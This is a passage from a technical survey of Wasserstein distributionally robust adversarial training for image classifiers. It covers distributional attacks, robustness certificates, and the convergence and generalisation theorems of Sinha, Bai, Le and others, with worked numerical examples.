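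With p = 2, the average squared move may be at most 0.04, so the four inputs share a total of 0.16. Their squared distances to the boundary are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36. All four errors lower accuracy equally, so the attacker moves the closest inputs first. Moving the first three uses 0.14, and the remaining 0.02 is enough to move 5.6% of the fourth input's probability, which leaves an accuracy of 23.6%. With p = 1, the limit applies to distances rather than squared distances, and the total is 0.8. Moving the first three inputs uses 0.6, and the remaining 0.2 is enough to move a third of the fourth input's probability, which leaves an accuracy of 16.7%.

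| p | First input moved | Second | Third | Fourth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.6% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 58.0% | 0% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 5.2% | 0% | 48.7% |
| ∞ | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

An attacker with four actual images cannot move 5.6% of one of them. Without splitting, the p = 1 and p = 2 attacks both stop at three inputs and leave 25%. Since a worst-case attack needs to split at most one example, the difference is at most 1/n for n examples, or 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 test images. Staib and Jegelka give a similar bound for the average loss. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance and no example moves farther than D, an attack that keeps every example whole comes within LD/n of the worst case.

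An attacker who maximises cross-entropy instead of the number of errors divides the budget differently, because the loss is steeper at some inputs than at others. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* with a two-dimensional dataset of three clusters. The attack moved inputs near the boundary further than the pointwise attack allows, but barely moved those in the most distant cluster.

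The exponent p determines how unevenly the attack can move the training examples. Staib and Jegelka trained networks on MNIST with δ = 0.1 and recorded how far the attack moved each example. As they raised p from 2 to 7, these distances concentrated around 0.1, the distance that pointwise training gives every example.

### The first-order expansion

For small radii, the gradients of the loss determine both the damage and the division of the budget. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derived the effect of a small Wasserstein ball on a general optimisation problem, with applications from option pricing to regression. Bai and colleagues adapted the result to a neural network with fixed parameters, and their formula for the 2-Wasserstein distance, given earlier, is one case of it. Let V(δ) be the worst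 average loss over the ball of radius δ, and let q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p > 1,

V(δ) = V(0) + δ · Υ + o(δ), where Υ = ( E_P₀[ ‖∇ₓ ℓ‖_*^q ] )^(1/q),

and o(δ) is an error that shrinks faster than δ. The dual norm ‖·‖_* of the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises per unit of distance in the steepest direction. It is the Euclidean length of the gradient if d is the Euclidean distance. If d is the largest change to any pixel, it is the sum of the absolute slopes.

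The formula comes from Hölder's inequality. Moving an example by a small vector U raises its loss by about ∇ₓℓ · U, which is at most ‖∇ₓℓ‖_* · ‖U‖. By Hölder's inequality, the average of this product is at most Υ times (E[‖U‖^p])^(1/p), and the second factor cannot exceed δ. An attacker reaches this bound by moving each example in its steepest direction over a distance of

δ · ( ‖∇ₓ ℓ‖_* / Υ )^(q−1).

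Take two examples with gradient norms 1 and 3, and let δ = 0.1.

| p | q | Rise in average loss | First example moves | Second example moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.113 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.224 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.241 | 0.017 | 0.155 |

For p = ∞, the rise depends on the mean gradient norm instead of the root mean square. As p approaches 1, the rise approaches 0.3, and the steeper example receives the whole budget and moves by 0.2. If both gradient norms were 2, the rise would be 0.2 for every p. So at small radii, a distributional attacker gains only when gradient norms differ between examples.

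The exponent p and the distance d can be chosen independently. According to Bai and colleagues, p controls flexibility between images and the norm controls flexibility between pixels. If d is the largest pixel change and p = ∞, the attack is the fast gradient sign method, with the same step δ for every image. If p = 2, the step is longer for images with larger gradients, and Bai and colleagues use this rule to build distributional attacks.

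The published theorems rest on different assumptions. Bartl and colleagues require 1 < p < ∞, a differentiable loss whose gradient does not grow too fast, and a gradient norm whose unit ball has no flat sides. Their theorem therefore excludes the largest-pixel distance, which most work on adversarial images uses, because the corresponding gradient norm is the sum of absolute slopes, whose unit ball has flat sides. Bai and colleagues cover this distance, as well as p = ∞, for losses that change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. Sinha and colleagues need a stronger condition, which limits how fast the gradient changes.

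At p = 1 the expansion can fail. Suppose all the data sit at 0 and the loss is max(0, |x| − 1), which is flat near the data and has slope 1 farther out. With δ = 0.1, a pointwise attack does not change the loss. The best p = 2 attack moves 0.25% of the probability to 2 and raises the average loss by 0.0025. The increase is δ²/4 in general, which agrees with the expansion because the gradient at 0 is zero and δ² shrinks faster than δ. A p = 1 attacker can move a smaller and smaller share of the probability farther and farther away, and the increase approaches 0.1. This limit is proportional to δ even though the gradient at every data point is zero.

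The same example shows a weakness of Υ, which Bartl and colleagues propose as a measure of robustness for neural networks because it does not depend on the architecture or on any particular attack algorithm. A network whose loss is flat at the data but rises steeply a short distance away has a low Υ and may still be easy to attack at the radii that matter in practice.

Bartl and colleagues also allow the parameters to change with the size of the attack, δ. To first order, choosing new parameters for each δ is no better than keeping the best parameters for δ = 0. The best parameters shift by an amount proportional to δ, but near a minimum this changes the ordinary loss only by an amount of order δ², and it reduces the robustness term by an amount of the same order. The exception is when several parameter settings share the lowest ordinary loss. The setting with the smallest Υ is then the best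 to first order. Such ties are plausible for large networks, which can often fit their training data in many ways.

### Gradient penalties and Lipschitz penalties

Regularisation adds a penalty to the average loss in order to steer training towards simpler or more stable models. By the expansion, Wasserstein robustness with a small radius is approximately a penalty of δ · Υ on the input gradients. The approximation omits curvature. For p = 2, suppose the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. A move u then raises the loss by at most ∇ₓℓ · u + M‖u‖²/2, and averaging over the examples gives

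V(δ) ≤ V(0) + δ · ( E_P₀[ ‖∇ₓ ℓ‖_*² ] )^(1/2) + Mδ²/2.

This upper bound holds at every radius, so a low right-hand side guarantees a low worst loss. *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) proves more general bounds of this type, with penalties on higher derivatives as well. Its results also cover transport costs that are not a power of a distance.

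For p = 1 the natural penalty is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in the loss per unit of distance between any two inputs. If the average move is at most δ, the average loss cannot rise by more than Lδ, so

V(δ) ≤ V(0) + Lδ.

The bound is exact if the loss is a convex function of the input and the inputs can take any value. The slope of a convex function never falls along a straight line, so in some directions the loss keeps rising at a rate close to L, however far the input moves. The attacker moves a tiny share of the probability very far in such a direction. The starting point then hardly matters, and the gain per unit of distance approaches L.

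A linear classifier with weights w, labels ±1 and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w · x)) is the standard example. Its Lipschitz constant is ‖w‖_*, so for p = 1

V(δ) = V(0) + δ‖w‖_*.

Training against the p = 1 attacker is thus ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights. If the distance is the largest change to any pixel, the penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Pixel values have a limited range, so an attacker on real images cannot move probability arbitrarily far, and the right-hand side is only an upper bound.

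Linear regression with squared error has an exact formula for p = 2. If r is the root mean squared error on the original data, the worst mean squared error over the ball is

V(δ) = (r + δ‖w‖_*)².

The attacker achieves this maximum by moving each input in proportion to its error. Expanding the square gives a first-order term of 2δr‖w‖_*, which matches the gradient formula. When distance is measured by the largest coordinate change, minimising the square root of V(δ) is the square-root lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients. Bartl and colleagues use their expansion to calculate how much this method shrinks the coefficients compared with ordinary least squares.

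Without convexity, the Lipschitz bound may be too high. Le and colleagues give an example with all the data at x = 2 and a loss equal to |x| for |x| ≤ 1 and to |x|/2 + 1/2 elsewhere. The Lipschitz constant is 1, but the worst loss over the p = 1 ball rises by only δ/2. The loss is steeper near 0, but moving from 2 towards 0 lowers it, and continuing past 0 never raises it as much as moving the same distance away from 0 would. The loss of a deep network is also not convex in its input, so in general its Lipschitz constant gives a certificate but not the exact worst loss.

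The robust surrogate smooths even a non-convex loss. When the transport cost is the plain distance and the surrogate is finite, Shafiee and colleagues identify it as the smallest function that is never below the loss and changes by at most γ per unit of distance. The surrogate replaces slopes steeper than γ with gentler ones by taking higher values around them.

### PGD training, TRADES and MART as one problem

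PGD training, the method of Mądry and colleagues named after projected gradient descent, uses only the loss on the perturbed input. Two other popular forms of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, add a penalty. TRADES combines the loss on the original input with a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for the original and the perturbed input. MART also penalises this difference, but gives more weight to inputs on which the network is unsure of the correct label. The basic distributional objective cannot express such a penalty because its loss depends only on the perturbed example.

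Bui and colleagues solve this by keeping a second copy of the input. They start from triples (x, x, y), let the attacker change the first copy at the usual cost, and set an infinite cost on changing the second copy or the label. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, write the same idea more directly, as a maximum over couplings:

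min over θ of sup over couplings π with (E_π[ d^p ])^(1/p) ≤ δ of E_π[ J_θ(x, x′, y) ].

A coupling contains both the original x and the perturbed x′, so J may depend on both. The three methods differ only in J. In the table, h(x) is the vector of predicted probabilities, h_y(x) is the predicted probability of the correct label, CE is the cross-entropy, and β > 0 sets the weight of the robustness term. BCE is the cross-entropy plus a term that increases with the highest probability the network assigns to a wrong label.

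| Method | J(x, x′, y) |
|---|---|
| PGD training | CE(h(x), y) + β · CE(h(x′), y) |
| TRADES | CE(h(x), y) + β · KL(h(x′), h(x)) |
| MART | BCE(h(x), y) + β · (1 − h_y(x)) · KL(h(x′), h(x)) |

Setting p = ∞ in the coupling problem gives the pointwise version of each method. Bui and colleagues reach it by another route. They keep the transport cost as it is up to ε, make it infinite beyond ε, and set the budget for the average cost to ε as well. No permitted move costs more than ε, so the average can never exceed the budget. The price γ in the dual problem can therefore fall to zero. For any γ > 0,

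γε + max over x′ of { J − γ c(x, x′) } ≥ max over x′ of J,

with both maxima over the uncertainty set of x, and the gap closes as γ approaches zero. What remains is the largest J in each uncertainty set, averaged over the examples.

The unified versions differ slightly from the original methods. The first row of the table includes the loss on the unperturbed input, which the objective of Mądry and colleagues lacks. The original MART chooses x′ to maximise the cross-entropy, whereas the unified version chooses it to maximise the Kullback-Leibler term, a difference that Bui and colleagues acknowledge.

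Bai and colleagues extended the first-order expansion to this objective in their 2025 paper. The expansion uses the gradient of J with respect to x′, evaluated at x′ = x. For TRADES as written in the table, this gradient is zero because the divergence between two predictions is never negative and equals zero when they coincide. The first-order term is therefore zero, and small perturbations raise the TRADES objective only at order δ². An attacker cannot use the gradient at the original image to choose a starting direction.

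An infinite jump in the cost is awkward for gradient methods, so Bui and colleagues replace it in training with a steep but finite slope beyond ε. Examples can then move slightly outside their uncertainty sets. In one of their runs, with ε = 0.031, the average largest pixel change was 0.034 at the end of training, and no pixel changed by more than 1.1ε. The gains they report over pointwise training therefore come from an attack that was still nearly pointwise, so they are weak evidence about attackers who concentrate a large budget on a few images.

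### Which guarantee implies which

At equal radius and with the same distance between inputs, an upper bound on the worst loss over a p-Wasserstein ball also holds for every larger exponent. A certificate for p = 1 therefore covers p = 2 and pointwise attacks (p = ∞), but pointwise certificates don't extend to smaller exponents. A pointwise attack that fools a network is also a valid distributional attack, but a network that withstands every pointwise attack may still fail against a distributional one. Le and colleagues point out that many certificates are for the p = 1 ball while standard attacks search only the p = ∞ ball, so a large gap between certified and measured robustness need not mean that either estimate is poor.

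A guarantee against pointwise attacks of size ε implies a weaker guarantee against distributional attacks with a smaller radius δ. By Markov's inequality, an attack within a p-Wasserstein ball of radius δ can move at most a share (δ/ε)^p of the probability farther than ε. A classifier that keeps accuracy A under every pointwise attack of size ε therefore has accuracy of at least A − (δ/ε)^p under the distributional attack. For example, a classifier with 80% accuracy at ε = 0.2 keeps at least 79% against a distributional attack with δ = 0.02 and p = 2, and at least 70% if p = 1.

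These implications concern the guarantees for a given network and do not make distributional training the best way to resist pointwise attacks. Suppose two networks have the same ordinary loss on two examples. The gradient norms are 1 and 3 for the first network and 2.2 on both examples for the second. With δ = 0.1, the p = 2 attack raises the loss by 0.224 for the first network and 0.22 for the second, so the second is better under the distributional training objective. The pointwise attack raises the loss by 0.20 and 0.22, so the first is better under the pointwise objective. Staib and Jegelka offer a similar explanation for why pointwise training did best against pointwise attacks on MNIST, although they also suspect that their distributional training had not reached its optimum.

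### A fixed limit or an average limit

A fixed limit suits a security requirement that applies to each input, such as a requirement that no change too small to notice may alter a decision. Someone who alters a photograph to get past a content filter should not be allowed a larger change because other people upload theirs unaltered. The pointwise objective also separates into one problem per image, so an upper bound for a single image is a guarantee about that image. The worst loss over a Wasserstein ball with finite p describes the dataset as a whole, and the average can be good even if the network fails completely on a few inputs.

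A limit on the average perturbation may also allow changes that no classifier should be expected to withstand. Bai and colleagues use δ = 8/255 and p = 2, and measure distance by the largest pixel change on a scale from 0 to 1. A uniform mid-grey image is within 0.5 of every possible image, so the p = 2 attacker can turn about 0.4% of the images plain grey. A p = 1 attacker with the same δ could do this to 6.3% of them. Assigning infinite cost to label changes assumes that a perturbed photograph of a cat still shows a cat, which is false for these grey images. The effect on accuracy is small at p = 2, but at p = 1 it could account for a noticeable part of the measured drop.

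The case for an average limit is strongest when the threat is uncertainty about the data. A new camera may blur a few images badly and leave most of them almost unchanged, so no single ε describes the change well. Sampling error is similarly uneven. Staib and Jegelka use the triangle inequality to argue that if the true distribution lies within δ₁ of the training sample, a guarantee for radius δ₁ + δ₂ around the sample also covers attacks of size δ₂ on unseen data. With p = ∞, almost every unseen image must have a training image with the same label within δ₁. A finite p requires the much weaker condition that the two distributions can be matched with a small average distance between paired images. Even so, the δ₁ that theory can guarantee for images is large, because the empirical distribution converges slowly in high dimensions.

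Users may want both kinds of robustness. Bai and colleagues (2025) define an objective that adds a p = 2 term and a p = ∞ term to the ordinary loss, each with its own weight. At the same δ, the p = ∞ term cannot exceed the p = 2 term, so including it mainly shifts the emphasis towards attacks that spread their budget evenly. They judged that training on the combined objective would take too much computation, so they take networks that already resist pointwise attacks and train them briefly against distributional ones.

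## Theorems on training and certification

Sinha and colleagues train a network by minimising the average robust surrogate at a fixed penalty parameter γ. Their method, WRM, repeats three steps:

1. Sample an example (x, y) from the training data.
2. Start at x and use gradient ascent to look for the input x̂ at which the loss minus γ times the transport cost is largest.
3. Update the parameters with the loss gradient at the perturbed example, θ ← θ − a · ∇_θ ℓ(θ; (x̂, y)), where a is the step size.

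In the experiments, step 2 consists of 15 gradient steps, and training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. PGD training has the same structure and a similar running time, but limits the perturbation by projection instead of by a penalty.

Step 3 treats x̂ as fixed, although the best perturbation changes with θ. It still gives the correct gradient of the surrogate, because a small shift in x̂ at the peak of the penalised loss does not change the peak's height to first order, and the transport cost does not depend on θ. For example, suppose a model predicts θx with loss (θx − y)² and squared-distance cost, where θ = 1, x = 1, y = 0 and γ = 3. The penalised loss x′² − 3(x′ − 1)² peaks at x′ = 1.5, where the loss is 2.25 and the penalty is 0.75, so the surrogate is 1.5. The loss gradient in θ is 2 at the original input and 4.5 at the perturbed one. The surrogate in this example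 equals 3θ²/(3 − θ²), and its derivative at θ = 1 is also 4.5.

### When the ascent finds the true maximum

Sinha and colleagues prove that gradient ascent finds the true surrogate if the loss is smooth and γ is high enough. Let M be the largest change in the input gradient of the loss per unit of distance. (They write it as L, which here stands for the Lipschitz constant of the loss itself.) A Taylor expansion around any point x₁ then gives

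ℓ(x′) ≤ ℓ(x₁) + ∇ℓ(x₁) · (x′ − x₁) + (M/2)‖x′ − x₁‖².

They also assume that the transport cost is 1-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as half the squared distance:

c(x, x′) ≥ c(x, x₁) + ∇c(x, x₁) · (x′ − x₁) + (1/2)‖x′ − x₁‖²,

where the gradient is with respect to the second argument. Write G(x′) = ℓ(x′) − γ c(x, x′) for the penalised loss. Multiplying the second inequality by γ and subtracting it from the first gives

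G(x′) ≤ G(x₁) + ∇G(x₁) · (x′ − x₁) − ((γ − M)/2)‖x′ − x₁‖².

If γ > M, the last term curves downwards in every direction. G is then strongly concave with a single peak, and each step of gradient ascent with a suitable step size shrinks the distance to that peak by at least a constant factor.

The threshold for γ depends on how the cost is scaled. With the plain squared distance ‖x′ − x‖², γ > M/2 is enough, because this cost has twice the curvature of half the squared distance. The regression example has M = 2 at θ = 1, and its penalised loss has a peak for every γ above 1. At γ = 1 the penalised loss is 2x′ − 1, which has no maximum. Sinha and colleagues use the plain squared distance in their experiments, so their general condition requires twice the necessary γ. With γ = 3, each ascent step of size 0.1 multiplies the distance to the peak by 0.6, and 15 steps reduce it from 0.5 to about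 0.0002.

In the same example M = 2θ², so γ = 3 is no longer high enough once θ reaches 1.8. The condition has to hold for all the parameters that training visits, and for a deep network nobody knows M exactly. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the condition approximately by computing the second derivatives of the loss at each training example. In their main MNIST experiment, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. When they halved γ, strong concavity failed for more than 10%. This check cannot rule out upward curvature away from the examples, so it supports the condition without proving it. Sinha and colleagues describe WRM at low γ as a heuristic, like other forms of adversarial training.

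A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(0, x), and its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so no finite M can bound the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose the loss is max(0, x), the example sits at −0.1 and γ = 2 under the squared distance. The slope there is zero, so gradient ascent does not move and returns the value 0. Moving to 0.15 would give a loss of 0.15 and a penalty of 0.125, so the true surrogate is 0.025. The same failure occurs at every γ for examples less than 1/(4γ) to the left of the jump. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations such as sigmoids or exponential linear units.

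A lemma by Sinha and colleagues shows that, for some choices of a ReLU network's parameters, it is NP-hard to compute the largest loss over a box, in which each input coordinate may vary within its own interval. The proof relies on earlier work by Katz and colleagues, who encoded 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula, as a question about a ReLU network. Sinha and colleagues also cite the lemma for the penalised surrogate, but the proof does not deal with a penalty. The lemma concerns the worst possible parameters, and trained networks may be easier.

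### Convergence and the inner error

Let F(θ) be the average surrogate. Sinha and colleagues prove that if γ > M and the step size suits the number of steps T, WRM satisfies

(1/T) · Σₜ E‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2K²τ/(γ − M) + σ · √(8SΔ/T).

Here τ is the inner error, the amount by which the value found in step 2 may fall short of the true maximum. K limits how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input and how fast the input gradient changes with the parameters. The variance of the sampled gradients is at most σ², and Δ is the most that training could lower F from its starting value. S limits how fast the gradient of F changes, and equals the corresponding constant for the ordinary loss plus K²/(γ − M).

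The second term falls as 1/√T, so taking a hundred times as many steps reduces it to a tenth. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent has the same rate on smooth non-convex problems. Both methods are guaranteed only to reach a point where the gradient is small, which may be a poor local minimum or a saddle point. If the loss is convex in θ, as it is for linear models with the usual losses, the same paper proves convergence to the best parameters.

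The first term comes from stopping the ascent early. By strong concavity, a point whose value is within τ of the maximum is at a squared distance of at most 2τ/(γ − M) from the maximiser. The squared error in the parameter gradient is then at most K² times this squared distance. These errors do not build up during training, but further training steps do not remove them. Reducing them requires more ascent steps per example, though few are needed while γ is well above M. As γ approaches M, both terms grow without limit, so the theorem applies only to fairly small perturbations.

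### A certificate for the worst average loss

After training, the surrogate also provides an upper bound on the worst loss. By duality, for every γ the worst average loss in the ball of radius ρ around P₀ is at most γρ + E_P₀[φγ(θ; Z)]. The average over P₀ is unknown, so Sinha and colleagues replace it with the average over the n training examples and add a statistical term εₙ(t). With probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

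sup over P with W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[ ℓ(θ; Z) ] ≤ γρ + (1/n) · Σᵢ φγ(θ; Zᵢ) + εₙ(t)

for all θ, ρ and γ at once. The proof compares two averages of a single function and never needs P₀ to lie in a Wasserstein ball around the sample. It therefore avoids the slow N^(−1/m) rate at which the empirical distribution approaches the true one.

The parameters θ depend on the same examples, so the comparison must hold for every network that training could have chosen. This makes the statistical term depend on the size of the family of networks. If the loss never exceeds B in absolute value,

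εₙ(t) = γ b₁ √(B/n) · ∫₀¹ √(log N(Bu)) du + b₂ B √(t/n),

where b₁ and b₂ are unspecified numerical constants. The covering number N(v) is the smallest number of functions such that every loss function in the family lies within v of one of them at every input. Robustness does not make the family larger in this sense. If two losses differ by at most v everywhere, so do their surrogates.

For a fixed γ, the certificate is a straight line in ρ, and the worst loss is a concave curve. Without its statistical term, the line touches the training sample's worst-loss curve at the achieved radius ρ̂ and never falls below it. In the earlier example, where the loss has slope 3, the worst-case increase is 3√ρ, and γ = 7.5 gives ρ̂ = 0.04.

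| Radius ρ | True increase in worst loss | Certificate with γ = 7.5 | γ that makes the certificate exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 15 |
| 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7.5 |
| 0.16 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 3.75 |

Because the theorem covers all γ, a user can train with one value and certify with another. But a larger radius calls for a lower γ, and below the smoothness threshold the computed surrogate may be too small to be a valid upper bound. Above the threshold, a user can correct for an unfinished ascent by adding ‖g‖²/(2(γ − M)) to the value reached, where g is the gradient of the penalised loss at that point. The value is at most this far below the maximum, so the sum is a valid upper bound.

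Sinha and colleagues also show that the achieved radius, which is the average transport cost on the training sample, is close to its value under P₀. For smooth losses and γ > M, the two differ by an amount of order √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters.

### From average loss to predictions

The certificate limits an average loss and therefore the error rate, but it does not show whether the network classifies a particular image correctly. When a network predicts a wrong label, it assigns the correct one a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the worst average loss is 0.2, at most 0.2/0.69, or 29%, of the predictions can be wrong. A certificate of 0.7 or more gives no information about accuracy.

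A single surrogate value gives a pointwise guarantee. By definition, the loss at x′ is at most φγ(θ; (x, y)) + γ c(x, x′). If φγ(θ; (x, y)) + γr is below log 2, the network correctly classifies every input within transport cost r of x, provided y is the correct label.

Duality holds for any distribution, including the empirical distribution of a test set. This gives the chain

average over test examples of the largest loss within cost ρ ≤ worst average loss in the ball around the test set ≤ γρ + average surrogate on the test set.

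The first quantity is the pointwise worst loss, so the same number applies to both kinds of attack. The statement has no statistical term because it concerns only these test examples and the labels the user gave them.

Extending a bound from the test set to P₀ adds a much smaller error term than extending one from the training set. The network's parameters do not depend on the test examples, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, replaces the covering numbers. If the loss lies between 0 and B and the user fixes γ in advance, 10,000 test examples determine the average surrogate to within 0.015B with 99% confidence. B can be large for cross-entropy, but the error term depends on the number of parameters only through B.

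The training-set version is far weaker. For a loss that is Lipschitz in d parameters, the first part of εₙ(t) is proportional to √(d/n). With a million parameters and 60,000 training images, √(d/n) ≈ 4.1 before multiplying by the remaining constants, while guessing uniformly among ten labels gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too large for security-critical uses and that covering numbers can become prohibitive for deep networks. They suggest margin-based complexity measures as a possible improvement. Their published plots of the certificate omit εₙ(t), so the curves show how closely training-set values track test performance but are not proven bounds on the loss under P₀.

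### Guarantees for learning from a sample

Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, study how close robust training on a sample comes to the best possible worst-case loss around P₀. They illustrate its benefit with a choice between two models when inputs are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. One model has a loss of 1 everywhere, and the other has a loss of 0 for inputs below 1 and a large loss, say 100, for inputs of 1 or more. Ordinary training always picks the second model because no training example reaches 1. Robust training with p = 2 and δ = 0.01 rejects it if some example lies within 0.1 of the boundary, because moving 1% of the probability to the boundary raises the average loss to 1. With 20 examples, this happens with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

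Their general theorem assumes that all losses have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, that inputs are at most D apart and that the training minimises the worst loss over the ball of radius δ exactly. The worst-case loss of the resulting model then exceeds the best possible value by at most

48C/√n + 48LD^p/(√n · δ^(p−1)) + a term of order 1/√n that depends on the confidence level.

C is the entropy integral, which adds up the square root of log N(v) over all scales v. The second term reflects the search for the best γ. Lee and Raginsky prove that this γ is at most L/δ^(p−1). For a slope of 3, p = 2 and δ = 0.2, the limit is 15 and the best γ is 7.5. They suggest running WRM over a grid of γ values up to this limit to approximate training at a prescribed radius.

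For p > 1, the second term grows without limit as δ approaches zero, although robust training then becomes ordinary training, for which finite bounds exist. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) criticises an earlier bound by Lee and Raginsky for this and derives a different bound. The first term is the greater obstacle for deep networks. Even for a loss that never exceeds 1, it equals 196 if C is 1,000 (the square root of a million parameters) and n is 60,000.

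If the radius is large enough, the robust training loss is itself an upper bound on the ordinary loss under P₀, with no added term. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn made the ball large enough to contain P₀, which leads to the slow rate. A smaller radius can suffice, because the worst loss over the ball can exceed the loss under P₀ even if P₀ lies outside it. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) used this in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* to prove exact bounds that avoid the curse of dimensionality. The bounds also cover shifted test data and versions of the problem with a regularised transport plan.

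According to *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024), that proof needs differentiable losses, the squared Euclidean cost and a restrictive condition on where the losses reach their maxima. An and Gao (2021) allowed piecewise smooth losses, but their result has abstract constants. Le and Malick require only a compact input space and a compact family of continuous losses with a finite entropy integral. These conditions admit ReLU networks with bounded parameters. The transport cost must be continuous and finite, so the cost of changing a label is high rather than infinite.

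Their theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the robust training loss is at least the population loss for every model in the family, provided that ρ > α/√n and n is large enough. Because ρ is an average cost, the radius δ in distance units shrinks like n^(−1/4) when the cost is the squared distance. For 60,000 examples, this factor is 0.064, compared with 0.986 in the earlier theorem. They also prove that, for moderate radii, the robust training loss exceeds the population loss by at most L(ρ + α/√n)^(1/p) if the cost is a distance to the power p.

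The result also assumes that the critical radius is positive. The critical radius is the smallest value, over all models, of the average transport cost of moving every example to its nearest point of maximum loss. At or above this radius, the worst loss around P₀ equals the maximum possible loss for at least one model, so the bound is not useful for that model. If any model has constant loss, the critical radius is zero, because every point maximises the loss.

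The theorem's usefulness depends on α, which is at least 48 times the product of the largest loss and the entropy integral. With a largest loss of 1 and an entropy integral of 1,000, α is at least 48,000, so with 60,000 examples the theorem requires ρ > 196. Sinha and colleagues report an average Euclidean length of 9.21 for an MNIST image, so turning a typical image blank moves it a squared distance of only about 85, and a ball of radius 196 would let the attacker erase every digit. Such constants come from general proofs and may be far from the best possible. For linear and logistic regression, Le and Malick can estimate the unknown quantities and recover rates similar to those of earlier specialised work. For a deep network, none of these sample guarantees gives a useful number at realistic sizes, and the held-out certificate is the practical alternative.

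### Lipschitz certificates

For the p = 1 ball, the Lipschitz bound V(0) + Lδ is a certificate that requires no search for perturbations. It is hard to find a small valid L for a network with many layers.

The fastest method multiplies together the largest stretching factor of each layer, which can overestimate L badly. Consider a network with two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose output is the first minus the second. The output equals x, so the network's Lipschitz constant is 1. But each layer has a stretching factor of √2, so the product is 2. This estimate is too large because the calculation treats both units as active at once, which no input can cause.

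A ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs that activate the same units. In such a region its Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of all the scores, is a product of the weight matrices with the rows of inactive units set to zero. Le and colleagues build on a result by Jordan and Dimakis (2020), who showed that the largest Jacobian over all reachable activation patterns gives the exact Lipschitz constant of the scores for almost all ReLU networks. If the r-norm measures distances between inputs and 1/r + 1/s = 1, cross-entropy has the Lipschitz bound

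L = 2^(1/r) · max over reachable patterns of ‖J‖_{r→s},

where ‖J‖_{r→s} is the largest s-norm of Jv over all vectors v with r-norm 1.

Le and colleagues pair this with a lower bound V(0) + lδ. Here l is the fastest rate at which one label's score gains on another's in a direction where an input can travel forever without leaving its linear region. An attacker can move a tiny share of the probability very far in this direction, where the cross-entropy rises at almost exactly that rate. If an input can travel forever within the steepest region along that region's steepest direction, and that direction also separates two labels as fast as the norm allows, then l = L and the certificate is exact.

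Le and colleagues show matching upper and lower bounds for a network with two inputs, two labels and eight hidden units. Larger networks have too many activation patterns to enumerate, so the paper also gives a weaker lower bound that uses only the patterns at the training examples. Both lower bounds assume unbounded inputs, so only the upper bound applies to images.

Le and colleagues state similar bounds for differentiable networks. The upper bound uses the largest Jacobian norm over all inputs and is valid for the same reason as before. The lower bound takes l to be the steepest rate at which one score gains on another at any single input, without requiring that slope to persist. Their proof refers back to the ReLU case, which depends on that requirement.

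Their own example of a loose Lipschitz bound, in which the worst loss rises by only δ/2 although the steepest slope is 1, casts doubt on this step. That loss has corners and does not come from a classifier, but a smooth network can behave in the same way. Let the correct label have the score 0 and the wrong label the score

g(x) = (x + tanh x)/2,

with all the data at x = 2. The slope of g is 1 at x = 0 and falls towards 1/2 in both directions. The cross-entropy log(1 + e^(g(x))) always increases with x, so moving left lowers it. To the right of 2 its slope stays below 1/2 and approaches 1/2 far away. The worst loss over the p = 1 ball is therefore V(0) + δ/2, but the stated lower bound is V(0) + δ. The smooth-network lower bound is thus false as stated. It could hold with l restricted to slopes that persist along an infinite ray, as in the ReLU theorem, and the upper bound is unaffected.

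The upper bound also extends to transformers. Le and colleagues bound the Jacobian by multiplying together one factor per block. For H blocks and inputs of size n, this bound grows like n^(H/2), apart from constants that depend on the architecture and the weights. With n = 100 and 12 blocks, n^(H/2) is 10¹², so the certificate is valid but far too large to use.

### Certified accuracy from random inputs

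Adding random noise to the input gives a bound that does not depend on the network's depth or weights. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*. Suppose a classifier adds normal noise with standard deviation s to every pixel before it makes a prediction, and let A(x, y) be the probability that the prediction for x is the label y. For two inputs at Euclidean distance d, the distributions of the noisy inputs overlap, and no event can differ in probability between them by more than

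ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/(2s)) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In particular, A(x′, y) is at least A(x, y) − ψ(‖x′ − x‖).

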